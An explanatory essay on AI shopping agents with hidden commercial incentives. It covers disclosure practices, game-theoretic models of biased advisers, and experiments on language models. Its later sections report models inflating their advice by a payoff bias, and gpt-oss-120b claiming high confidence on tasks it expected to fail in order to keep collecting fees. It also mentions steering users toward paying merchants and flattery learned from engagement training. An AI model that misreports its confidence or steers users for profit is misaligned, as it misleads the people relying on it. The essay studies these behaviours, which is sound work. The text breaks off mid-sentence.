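# How users learn which AI agents to trust when the agents' incentives are hidden

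## The problem of several advisers and undisclosed interests

An AI agent is an AI system that advises a user or acts on their behalf, for example by comparing products, booking a hotel or paying for a purchase. By the end of 2026, many people were using agents to help them shop. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare products and decide what to buy. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up within about six weeks, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was over $200.

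One person may use several such systems: the free version of ChatGPT for questions, Muse for errands, a shop's own assistant when buying from that shop, and an assistant at work that the employer pays for. The advice looks much the same whoever stands to gain from it. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something*, a Schneier on Security essay on advertising in AI systems, gives the example of a traveller whose agent recommends a particular airline. The airline may be the best one for the trip, or it may pay for every mention, and the traveller cannot tell which from the answer. After taking the flight, the traveller knows whether it was pleasant but has learned nothing about the flights the agent left out.

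Clients of doctors, brokers and estate agents have long been in this position, so much of the relevant theory and evidence is older than AI.

### Principals, incentives and steering

A principal is a party whose interests an agent serves. The user is normally one, the company that runs the agent is nearly always another, and an advertiser, a shop or an employer may be a third. Problems arise not from having several principals but when a principal is undisclosed, meaning that nobody has told the user about it, or when an incentive is hidden. A hidden incentive is a reward to the agent's operator or maker that depends on what the user does and that the user does not know about. An incentive that a company publishes on a help page can therefore still be hidden from most of its customers.

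Steering means moving a user towards an option because it pays someone else, when another option would serve the user better. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a formula that makes the first half of this definition exact. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the situation, such as the conversation so far. Write π for a commercial intervention in the way the system produces its answer, and ∅ for no intervention. The commercial influence on x is then

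$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c),$$

the change that the intervention makes to the probability of the system recommending x or the user selecting it. If an agent would name a certain hotel in 10% of its answers without a payment and in 30% with one, the influence is 20 percentage points.

To count as steering, the recommendation must also meet the second half of the definition, that the user did not get a better option. The hotel may be the best one for this user, and the payment may only have brought it to the agent's notice. Qiu and Mei accept that a person short of time can gain from a system that brings up relevant products. The user has difficulty checking either half of the definition because they never see what the agent would have recommended without the payment.

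An incentive alone is even weaker evidence of steering, because a company can have an incentive and not act on it. It is still a reason to look for steering, which researchers have measured directly in tests of AI models. A seller can also distort an agent's advice without paying the operator, by writing a product description that exploits a weakness in the model. The user gets worse advice, but the operator has no hidden incentive, so the right remedy is better security.

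### Reliance and feedback

Reliance is whether a user follows, discounts or ignores advice. Trust, as surveys measure it, is what the user reports. The two can differ, since a person who says they distrust chatbots may still buy the first product a chatbot lists. Trust is calibrated when the user relies on each agent to the extent that its advice serves them. Users can rely on an agent too much or too little. Schneier on Security describes rampant speculation among ChatGPT users who believed they were seeing paid placements in its answers, when OpenAI had announced its first advertising test but not yet begun it. If OpenAI's account of its product is right, those users were discounting good advice.

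To calibrate their trust in an adviser, users need ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards, from a source other than the adviser, whether the advice was right. Some purchases provide very little of it. Economists call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but never learns whether it needed the new part. Shopping advice is partly a credence good even when the product is not. After a week, the owner of a vacuum cleaner knows whether it cleans, but not whether the agent passed over a better one at the same price.

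### Competence and loyalty

A user has to learn how good each agent's judgement is (its competence) and whether the agent uses that judgement for the user's benefit (its loyalty). Three invented shopping agents show how competence and loyalty combine.

| Agent | Share of purchases it steers | Turn out well when not steered | Turn out well when steered | Turn out well overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
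| A (able, loyal) | none | 80% | n/a | 80% |
| B (able, disloyal) | one in five | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| C (less able, loyal) | none | 70% | n/a | 70% |

B's overall figure is the weighted average of its two kinds of purchase: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 65% = 77%. By this measure B serves the user better than C, although B is disloyal and C is not. A user who discovers the steering and moves from B to C gets seven fewer good purchases in every hundred. If steered purchases still turned out well 65% of the time, B would have to steer two purchases in three before it fell to C's level. If B still steered one in five, the share of steered purchases that turn out well would have to fall to 30%.

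The user should care about loyalty as well as the overall rate, partly because a loyal agent with slightly poorer judgement might also score 77%, and the user ought to treat that agent differently from B. B fails where its operator earns a commission. If B steers users only on hotels, for example, a user who knows this can book hotels through A and use B for everything else at no loss. B's failures can also increase suddenly if its operator signs a new commission agreement.

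The other reason is that the measure counts a purchase as good if the product turns out well, even if the user overpaid. Suppose the user gains $100 from a good purchase at a fair price and nothing from a bad one. B's lead over C is then worth $7 per purchase on average. But B steers one-fifth of purchases, so if each of those costs $35 too much, the user loses an average of $7 per purchase and the lead disappears. The user wouldn't notice, because the products would work as well as before.

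### Advertising

Advertising is the most familiar source of such incentives, and the companies have disclosed a fair amount about it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, they may appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu plans. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages and features. Advertisements are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI states that they do not influence answers, that they run on systems separate from the chat model, and that by default the model cannot see which advertisement the user has been shown. The advertising system does use the conversation, and when several advertisements qualify, advertisers' bids help to decide which comes first.

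If the product works as OpenAI describes, the incentive affects what appears below the answer but not the answer itself. Users can't confirm this from a chat window, but the description is specific enough for an outside auditor to test.

Qiu and Mei collected the official positions of other large assistants as of May 2026:

| Assistant | What the company had disclosed by May 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Ads may appear above, below and, in some markets, within the summary; Google's existing auction systems rank them |
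| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer; the whole conversation can trigger them, and a short text explains the connection |
| Meta AI (Meta's general chatbot) | Chats may shape the ads a user sees across Meta's platforms; Meta discloses no paid placement inside the chat |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products directly; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, no unsolicited product placements |

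Google's arrangement puts paid material closest to the generated text, and all users get it by default. But Qiu and Mei found no public record of any deployed system that auctions space in the wording of an answer. The distinction between placing promotion near an answer and writing it into the answer matters because people often fail to notice the second kind.

Anthropic's promise for Claude is the broadest of these, but it is about advertising. It would not cover a commission on a purchase the user asked for, or how the company trains the model.

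### Commission on sales

A commission is a more direct incentive than an advertisement below an answer because it ties the operator's income to the purchase itself. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, it planned to take a cut of the sales (Jackson, 2025, *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*). The company soon moved away from the feature, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

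OpenAI's current shopping agents are the Dots, personal assistants that take on ongoing tasks without waiting for a prompt. Since November 2026 they have been able to pay through ChatGPT Wallet. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Citing CNBC, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI takes no cut for now. On 2 December the company extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the US, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

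OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists the plans that include Dots, and the help page describes all of them as free of advertisements. So by the company's own account, a Dot currently has neither of the two obvious commercial incentives. In one of the announcement's examples, a Dot acts against the shop's interest. It notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

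The qualifier "for now" matters, however. Constantin also reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. A commission introduced after that change would come when many users had stopped looking at individual purchases.

Meta has been more open about wanting a share of sales. In its launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta described Muse as free for most of what people need and promised not to share conversations with its advertising systems, but did not mention fees from merchants. Meta also said that the product contains no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Then on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investment analysts that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, as Osmonbekov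 reported.

These statements are consistent, but a user who heard only the first two could still misunderstand who will pay for Muse. The plan is evidence of an incentive, but not yet of steering. The incentive will depend on the terms. If every merchant paid the same percentage, Meta would gain from more sales and more expensive products, but would have no reason to prefer one shop to another at the same price. If rates differed, or if some merchants paid nothing, Meta would have a reason to prefer the shops that paid more.

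### The seller's own agent

An agent can be biased without payment from an outside party if its operator is also the seller or runs the marketplace. Qiu and Mei call this self-preferencing and treat it separately from paid advertising because they see antitrust enforcement as the remedy for self-preferencing and disclosure as the remedy for advertising.

Amazon is the clearest example. It blocks outside AI agents from buying on its site and, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Inquisitr, wants shoppers to use its own agent, Alexa. Shoppers who use Alexa there know that Amazon runs it, but they do not know how much Amazon earns on each product the agent might suggest. Because of the block, they also cannot send a rival agent to make the same purchase and compare the results.

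Muse is a less clear case. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file, revealed by State of Brand, that appears to contain Muse's shopping instructions. Under these rules, Muse checks at most three web stores per request and offers checkout inside the chat only for items in Meta's catalogue. This gives merchants who list their goods with Meta an advantage. There may be an innocent reason, such as checkout working more reliably with those listings, and nothing in the rules shows that any merchant paid for its position.

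### Employers and engagement

An employer that supplies an agent to its staff is a principal too. OpenAI now enables Dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to its December announcement. Most questions an employee asks such an agent will raise no conflict, but an employee might also ask whether to claim overtime, or which of two health plans to choose when one costs the firm more. The absence of advertisements on Enterprise accounts doesn't remove conflicts like these, because the employer that bought the software has a stake in the answers.

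The last route is through training and involves no seller or employer. Developers can train a model on signs that users liked an answer or came back for more, and the model may learn to please users. A shopping agent trained this way would tend to praise whatever the user already had in mind. Nobody pays for a particular recommendation, but the developer profits when users keep coming back. OpenAI states that it does not optimise for time spent and puts user trust ahead of revenue. However, time spent is only one such signal, and a user's approval of individual answers is another.

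Companies that earn money from advertising elsewhere have a related reason to keep people talking. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Meta would use conversations with Meta AI to target advertisements, and that people could opt out only by not using the chatbot. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that the obvious next concern was whether the chatbot would start nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target, though she had not observed this. Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse, its other assistant, out of its advertising systems, so a user who assumes that both assistants follow the same rule will be wrong about one of them.

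## Theory: what the word of one biased adviser is worth

A user who suspects that an agent earns a commission still has to decide how much to rely on its advice. Ignoring the advice wastes whatever the agent knows, while following it exactly in effect lets the agent make the choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has fairly exact answers for a single adviser with a single bias, but most of them assume that the user knows a good deal about the adviser's motives.

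### Signals and cheap talk

A signal is anything an informed party does from which an uninformed party can draw a conclusion. Some signals cost more to send when they are false. A long warranty costs the maker of a reliable vacuum cleaner little and the maker of a bad one a lot, so a buyer can learn something from the offer. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check when they arrive. For example, an agent can write "this hotel suits you best" as easily about the worst hotel in town as about the best.

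Cheap talk can still be informative when the agent's and user's interests overlap. An agent that gains nothing from the user's choice of hotel has no reason to mislead them. An agent whose only goal is to sell the most expensive room will recommend that room regardless of what it knows, so the user learns nothing from the recommendation. Most commercial advice falls between these two cases.

To work out what gets through in between, theorists look for an equilibrium, meaning a way of advising and a way of responding that neither side would gain by changing alone. There is always an equilibrium in which the user ignores every message, so the adviser has no reason to put any meaning into them. Economists call this babbling, and the useful question is how much better the two sides can do.

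### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what an adviser's word is worth when the adviser's wishes differ from the user's in a known way. In the standard example, the adviser sees a number ω, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The user then picks an action a. The user's loss is (a − ω)² and the adviser's is (a − ω − b)², so the user's best action is ω, while the adviser's is higher by b, the bias.

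Suppose the right price for a user's next laptop is somewhere between $500 and $1,500. The agent knows the right price, but because of a commission it would like the user to spend $120 more. If we rescale the $1,000 range to run from 0 to 1, the agent's bias b is 0.12.

The agent can't simply name the right price. If the user believed it, the agent would do better by adding $120. A user who knew this would subtract $120, and the agent would then want to add more. Vaguer messages can survive, in which the agent says only which range the price falls in and the user spends the midpoint of that range. For this to be stable, an agent whose user sits exactly on the boundary between two ranges must not care which of them it names. Writing the boundaries as t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1, that condition works out as

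$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b.$$

Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, the widths must add up to 1, which fixes the width of the lowest:

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2N(N-1)b}{N}.$$

Each range must have a positive width, so N can be at most the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. For b = 0.12, the expression is 0.48 with two ranges and 1.44 with three, so the agent can send at most two different messages, and the boundary between the ranges is at 0.26. In the example, the user spends $630 if the agent says "below $760" and $1,130 if it says "above $760". If the user's right price is exactly $760, the agent would prefer a purchase of $880, which is halfway between those two amounts.

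| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Boundaries | User's typical miss on the laptop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | $115 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | $162 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | $188 |
| 0.25 or more | no informative message | none | $289 |

The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error. At b = 0.08 the third message adds almost nothing, because the lowest range covers only 1.3% of cases. At b = 0.25 not even two ranges are possible, so the user has to guess, as they would without an adviser.

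The user in this model does not overspend on average. The two purchases of $630 and $1,130, weighted by how often each occurs, average $1,000, which is also the average right price. The harm comes entirely from lost information, which hurts the agent too. The agent's expected loss is the user's loss plus b², but it would lose only b² if it could prove it always told the truth. So a biased agent has its own reason to want its honesty to be checkable.

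Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this partitioned form under much more general assumptions. With some further assumptions, they also showed that the user does better as the two sides' preferences get closer, provided both settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified errors in the original proof that partition equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

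### When the user does not know the bias

Suppose the laptop buyer wrongly believes that the agent has no bias. The agent names $820 when the right price is $700, and the buyer spends $820. By the model's own measure, this buyer does better than the well-informed one, missing by at most $120 while the informed buyer typically misses by $188. A user who knows the bias and deliberately lets the agent choose does just as well as the buyer who is fooled.

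This works only because the bias is small. If the agent wanted $500 more, a credulous buyer would do worse than one who ignored the agent, and a buyer who does not know b cannot tell which case applies. The measure also overstates the value of the agent's advice, because it treats overpaying and underpaying by a dollar as equally bad, whereas the credulous buyer's errors are all overpayments that go to the seller.

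Users more often suspect a bias without being sure of it. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an adviser who may or may not be loyal, and the last round of that model shows how far to discount what the adviser says. Take two hotels that are equally likely to be the better one, only one of which pays commissions. The agent's private judgement is right with probability γ. With probability λ the agent is loyal and reports that judgement; otherwise it always recommends the paying hotel. When the agent recommends the paying hotel, the probability that this hotel really is better is

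$$\frac{1-\lambda+\lambda\gamma}{2-\lambda}.$$

If the agent's judgement is right 80% of the time and half of all agents are loyal, a recommendation of the hotel that disloyal agents promote has a 60% chance of being right. A recommendation of the other hotel has an 80% chance, because only a loyal agent would make it.

This way of discounting requires the user to know which hotel pays. Suppose the user knows only that half of all agents have been bought and that either hotel could be the buyer. Every recommendation then has a 65% chance of being right. Measured by squared error, the advice provides a quarter of the benefit of advice from an agent known to be loyal, compared with a third when the user knows who pays. So in this example, telling the user who pays helps somewhat, even if the user never learns whether this particular agent acts on the payment.

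### What language models do when given a bias

The equilibrium describes an adviser that has worked out its best policy, but language models may behave differently. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the adviser's role in the game above. Each model was given the state, the bias and the payoff rule, then sent one short message. They used five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12 and three basic prompts: one neutral, one stressing the model's own payoff and one stressing honesty. Including later additions, they collected 39,569 messages.

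The models announced the true number plus their bias (ω + b) rather than a vague range. When the bias was zero, every model stated the number exactly, and when it was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of ω + b. On a scale from 0 (a message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything), the best equilibrium at b = 0.12 allows 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82. That average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Telling a model to maximise its payoff instead of stressing honesty made almost no difference to how much it revealed. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that people in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium allows.

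The messages were informative but inaccurate, so how much this should reassure users depends on what they know. The receiver in the benchmark was a statistical program fitted to past messages paired with the true states, so it learned the offset and removed it. A laptop buyer who has never seen the true states takes $820 at face value.

When told how many ranges the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. Some of this success may come from recalling a textbook formula seen in training. When the models were told an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash went back to the correct partition at all often, in 9% to 35% of messages.

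None of the models used this ability unprompted, and in this setting they had no reason to. When the receiver has already learned to interpret the sender's messages, vagueness only increases the sender's loss, and the hint raised that loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the benchmark does not test what models do when vagueness benefits the sender.

They also report a mistake that matters for anyone who audits agents. Their first analysis program scored GPT-5.5 as dividing the scale in two when it had been stating the exact seven-range partition. No check inside the program revealed the error, and they found it by scoring the text of the messages directly.

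### Reputation and rising stakes

When an agent gives advice repeatedly, the user can compare what it said with what happened. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another party of uncertain motives. An adviser becomes credible by being accurate repeatedly. Because credibility is valuable, even a disloyal adviser has a reason to be accurate until it can gain more by using its reputation to mislead than by keeping it.

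Suppose a user will ask an agent about a $50 kettle, then a $100 coffee machine, then a $1,000 laptop. Steering earns a disloyal agent 10% of the price. The user always discovers steering after the purchase and then leaves for good, so the agent can steer only once. Steering would earn it $5 on the kettle, $10 on the coffee machine and $100 on the laptop. It therefore gives honest advice on the kettle and the coffee machine, then steers on the laptop.

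Suppose the user starts out 70% sure the agent is loyal and will rely on it for the laptop if they are more than 60% sure. If they are right about how disloyal agents behave, they are still only 70% sure after two good purchases, because a disloyal agent would have produced the same record.

The result changes if the user starts with a 50% belief that the agent is loyal. A clean record is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that disloyal agents fail to keep one. If they all waited to steer, the user would still be at 50% when the laptop came up and would buy without the agent. So in equilibrium disloyal agents must sometimes steer early. If a third of them do, a clean record raises the user's belief to 60%.

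Both versions assume the user always detects steering. With a credence good, the user may never detect it, and a disloyal agent could then steer on all three purchases and keep its reputation. The user's threat to leave also deters the agent less if the agent can come back under another name.

A user might try to benefit from rising stakes by starting an agent on small tasks. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a repeated cheap-talk game in which one of the players sets the stakes. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best equilibrium starts with small stakes and raises them, and a larger conflict means a smaller start and faster growth. The future has to be worth enough to a biased player to keep that player behaving well now. But in this game the player with the hidden bias receives the information and acts on it, so the result only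 weakly supports a rule about testing advisers. The laptop example shows why such a rule could fail, since an agent that expects to sell a laptop loses little by giving honest advice about kettles.

### When loyal advisers distort

Concern for reputation can also distort the advice of an adviser who wants exactly what the user wants. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. She is not racist, but if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will be more likely to believe that she is and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend the policy so that he keeps listening to her.

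The two-hotel example shows the size of this effect. Suppose the user will take a second trip and starts 50% sure that the agent is loyal. If loyal agents report honestly and disloyal ones always recommend the paying hotel, an agent that recommends the other hotel must be loyal. If the agent recommends the paying hotel and it turns out worse than its rival, the user's belief that the agent is loyal falls to 17%. If it turns out better, the belief still falls to 44% even though the advice was correct, because disloyal agents recommend the paying hotel more often than loyal ones do.

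A loyal agent that thinks the paying hotel is better therefore has some reason to name the other one. With these numbers, and a disloyal agent that weighs both trips equally, the loyal agent gains from lying once the second decision matters about 12 times as much as the first. Two hotel bookings are unlikely to differ that much in importance, but a restaurant recommendation and a later choice of pension easily could.

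Morris proves that when reputation matters enough to advisers, no information gets through. Loyal advisers avoid the suspicious recommendation, which makes it more suspicious, and disloyal advisers then gain little by making it because nobody would believe them. Both kinds end up saying much the same thing, and the user stops listening. But a watchful user also makes disloyal advisers less biased and learns something about which advisers are loyal. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from lost information, depending on the model's parameters. Reputation can also distort advice in the other direction. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

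### The Confidence Game

The advisers so far differed only in loyalty, but a user also has to learn about competence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models both. In each round, a user has a task and an AI agent reports how confident it is of succeeding. The user either does the task or delegates it to the agent for a fee. The agent collects the fee even if it fails, and the user sees how well it performs only after delegating.

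In the version the team tested, a completed task is worth 1.00 to the user, doing it personally takes effort worth 0.50, and the agent's fee is 0.10. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. That chance is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. An able agent draws easy tasks 80% of the time and a less able one 20%. An honest agent reports its true chance, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees over two rounds. The user starts with a belief about how likely the agent is to be honest and how likely it is to be able.

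Honest reporting by every agent cannot be an equilibrium. If the user expected it, they would take a high-confidence report to mean an easy task, and since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, they would put any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, fail, keep the fee and lose no trust. Strategic agents would therefore lie, and the user's expectation would be wrong.

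A user who expects some bluffing can lose trust in an agent after it fails, but often not enough to stop delegating. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the agent is honest and 50% sure that it is able, and assumes that strategic agents always claim high confidence. If the agent claims high confidence and fails, the user becomes only 57% sure that it is honest but 58% sure that it is able, because able agents have more easy tasks to report. The next high-confidence report still implies a 62% chance of success, so the user delegates again. A user who began only 50% sure of the agent's honesty would be 13% sure after the failure and would stop delegating.

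A strategic agent with the first kind of reputation bluffs on every hard task. With the second kind, it always bluffs if it puts more than 46% of the weight on the current round. Below that, it bluffs on only some of the hard tasks, at a rate that depends on what the user believes about it. It cannot stop altogether, because failures would then look innocent and bluffing would carry no penalty.

The opposite distortion is also possible, since an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by talking the user out of delegating. But an agent will hide its confidence on easy tasks only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

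Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from the incentive and not from poor self-knowledge. Over about 4,000 trials, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of easy tasks. Where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

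In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its chance of correctly answering each of 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Outside the game, it was 82% confident on average and right 73% of the time. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons the team could not identify. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 74% of the time inside the game, compared with 87% outside it.

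The potential gain from delegation is the difference between the user's results with a perfectly honest agent and with no agent. A user who took the biased agent's reports at face value lost 68% of that gain. Of that loss, 71% remained even for a sophisticated user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed and what share of agents were honest and able.

A simple count shows why knowing about the agent's bias does not help the user more. Suppose a strategic agent draws 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones and, reporting as gpt-oss-120b did, claims high confidence on 49 of the easy tasks and 28 of the hard ones. It will complete about 46 of those 77 tasks, or just under 60%. A user who understands this should stop delegating, and so loses the benefit of the 49 easy tasks. The user can't pick them out because their reports are identical to those for the 28 hard tasks.

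This is also the main reason the two tests of language models look so different. In the honesty benchmark, the models exaggerated by a constant amount on a continuous scale. Different truths therefore still produced different messages, and a calibrated receiver could undo the exaggeration. The Confidence Game had only two possible reports. Even on the mathematics questions, where the model could state any number from 0 to 1, it chose exactly 1 in 56% of its reports inside the game. A shopping agent's "buy this one" is closer to the second case. Even a user who knows that the agent inflates its praise can't infer from that sentence which product it would otherwise have named.

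A larger share of able agents reduced the harm but did not remove it. When every agent was strategic, a user who believed the reports was worse off than with no agent if fewer than 64% of the agents were able. Even if all of them were able, the user still lost 36% of the possible gain.

### What the results depend on

The 56% comes from one model, gpt-oss-120b, with a prompt that described it as strategic and instructed it to maximise its payoff. This is very different from a company merely profiting when users delegate. Four other prompts for the same game gave rates from 62% to 86%, so the 56% is the lowest of the five. The direction of the effect seems reliable for this model, but its size could be quite different for another model or a deployed product.

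A formula, rather than a person, played the user, updating its beliefs perfectly from a starting point that the agent also knew. Theorists call this common knowledge of the prior, and it is probably the least realistic assumption here, because nobody can tell a ChatGPT user what share of agents are loyal. It also affects the results. In the team's calculations, a user who knew how strategic agents report but misjudged the population could do worse than one who believed every report. When all the agents were strategic, this happened once more than 73% of them were able, because the wary user turned down too much good help. The formula also never delegates a task just to learn about the agent, as a curious person might, so it misses the evidence such trials would provide.

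The game lasts two rounds, so agents have no reputation to protect in the second. The team did not observe that round but assumed that strategic agents always bluff in it, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the credulous user's loss. They argue that the second round can represent all later rounds of a longer relationship. That is reasonable for explaining why agents bluff, since any agent must weigh a fee now against trust later, but it is less convincing as a basis for the 68%. A company that expects to serve a user for years doesn't know which round will be the last, so it might behave better for longer or, as in Sobel's theory, wait for a larger purchase before steering the user.

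All of these models also assume that advisers can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with an older line of work in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. Shopping advice has elements of both. A user can check a price or a screen size in a minute, and a false one may bring complaints or a lawsuit. The claim that no other laptop would have suited the user better is much harder to check, and it is the claim that a commission is most likely to distort.

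## Theory: what a user gains by consulting several biased advisers

A biased agent limits what the user can learn, even when the user knows the bias exactly. Whether asking another agent helps depends more on how the agents' biases are related than on how large the biases are.

### The same bias or opposite biases

The laptop buyer's right price is again $700, and an agent would like them to spend $120 more. A second agent has the same bias, and both agents know the right price. The buyer asks each one separately and spends the lower of the two amounts. If one agent names $700, the other gains nothing by naming $820, because the buyer ignores the higher figure. Naming less than $700 would hurt it, because the buyer would spend even less than it wants. Truth-telling by both agents is therefore an equilibrium. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*,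 credit Krishna and Morgan with the general result that perfectly informed experts can be fully truthful in equilibrium if they report simultaneously.

This equilibrium is fragile. If both agents name $820, the buyer spends $820 and both agents gain, so two agents under common control could easily defeat the rule. The rule also works less well when agents make honest mistakes, because the lower of two figures is often too low.

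The rule also fails if the second agent sees the first one's answer. Suppose the buyer pastes the first agent's figure, $820, into the second agent's chat. The second agent prefers $820 to $700, so it agrees. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision maker consults two experts in turn, and no equilibrium reveals the whole truth. Consulting both is never worthwhile if they are biased in the same direction, but always is if they are biased in opposite directions. An agent that wants the buyer to spend less gains by contradicting an inflated figure, and the first agent has to allow for that. With opposite biases, adding a round of rebuttals can bring out the whole truth.

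Shopping agents probably share a bias more often than they oppose each other, because a percentage commission pays more when the user spends more.

### Questions with more than one part

Many purchases involve several decisions, or dimensions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that with at least two advisers and at least two dimensions, full revelation is possible in nearly all cases, however large the conflict of interest.

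In the simplest case, a traveller consults two agents about how much to spend on a flight and how much on a hotel. One agent earns commission on hotels and the other on flights. The traveller takes flight advice from the agent paid by hotels and hotel advice from the agent paid by airlines. Each agent then controls only the decision it has no reason to lie about.

The method also works when neither agent is neutral on either decision. Suppose the right amounts are $400 for the flight and $600 for the hotel. Agent X earns commission on everything and favours spending $100 more on each. Agent Y belongs to an airline and favours moving $100 from the hotel to the flight. X has no stake in the difference between the two amounts, and Y has no stake in the total. If X recommends $550 and $750 and Y recommends $450 and $550, the traveller should take the $200 difference from X and the $1,000 total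 from Y, which gives $400 and $600. The traveller only needs to know the direction in which each agent exaggerates, not the amount.

The working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that, with simultaneous reports and quadratic losses like those in the laptop example, it is sufficient for the advisers' biases to be linearly independent, meaning that they do not lie along a single line. Two agents that earn the same commission on everything do not meet this condition. The user can rely on their advice about how to split the money, but not about how much to spend.

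### Laboratory tests

Vespa and Wilson tested whether people can use advice in this way in *Communication with multiple senders* (2016). Two senders saw the correct answer to a two-part question, and each recommended an answer to a receiver who knew both senders' biases. There were 129,600 equally likely answers. When each sender shared the receiver's interests on one part of the question, as in the simple flight-and-hotel case, receivers chose exactly the right answer just under a quarter of the time, and many of their other choices were close.

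When the experimenters rotated the biases, so that receivers had to combine information across the two parts, the results no longer closely matched full revelation. The senders behaved as before. In every version, most exaggerated in the direction of their own interest, and a receiver who reasoned correctly could have corrected for it. *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the senders supplied enough information for nearly full revelation.

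Receivers instead treated the two parts as unrelated questions. When the senders were biased in opposite directions, receivers averaged the recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased sender. When the senders were biased in the same direction, receivers often took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. A traveller who did this with the answers from X and Y would average the hotel figures to get $650, which is $50 too high, and would have to guess how much to subtract from the lower flight figure of $450.

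The experimenters also told these receivers both biases, which users of AI agents don't know. The results suggest that people can follow a rule such as "trust this agent about flights" but rarely work out a less obvious one, even when they have all the information they need.

The theory is also weaker when some combinations of answers are impossible. One adviser's lie can then produce a combination that the user knows can't be true, and the theory's predictions depend on an assumption about what the user would believe. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested this in the laboratory and, according to Vespa and Wilson, found that advisers revealed significantly less information where such contradictions could arise.

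### Competition between misaligned agents

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when competition between AI agents serves a user as well as one perfectly loyal agent would. Their condition is about the whole set of agents. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be agent i's payoff. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every set of facts

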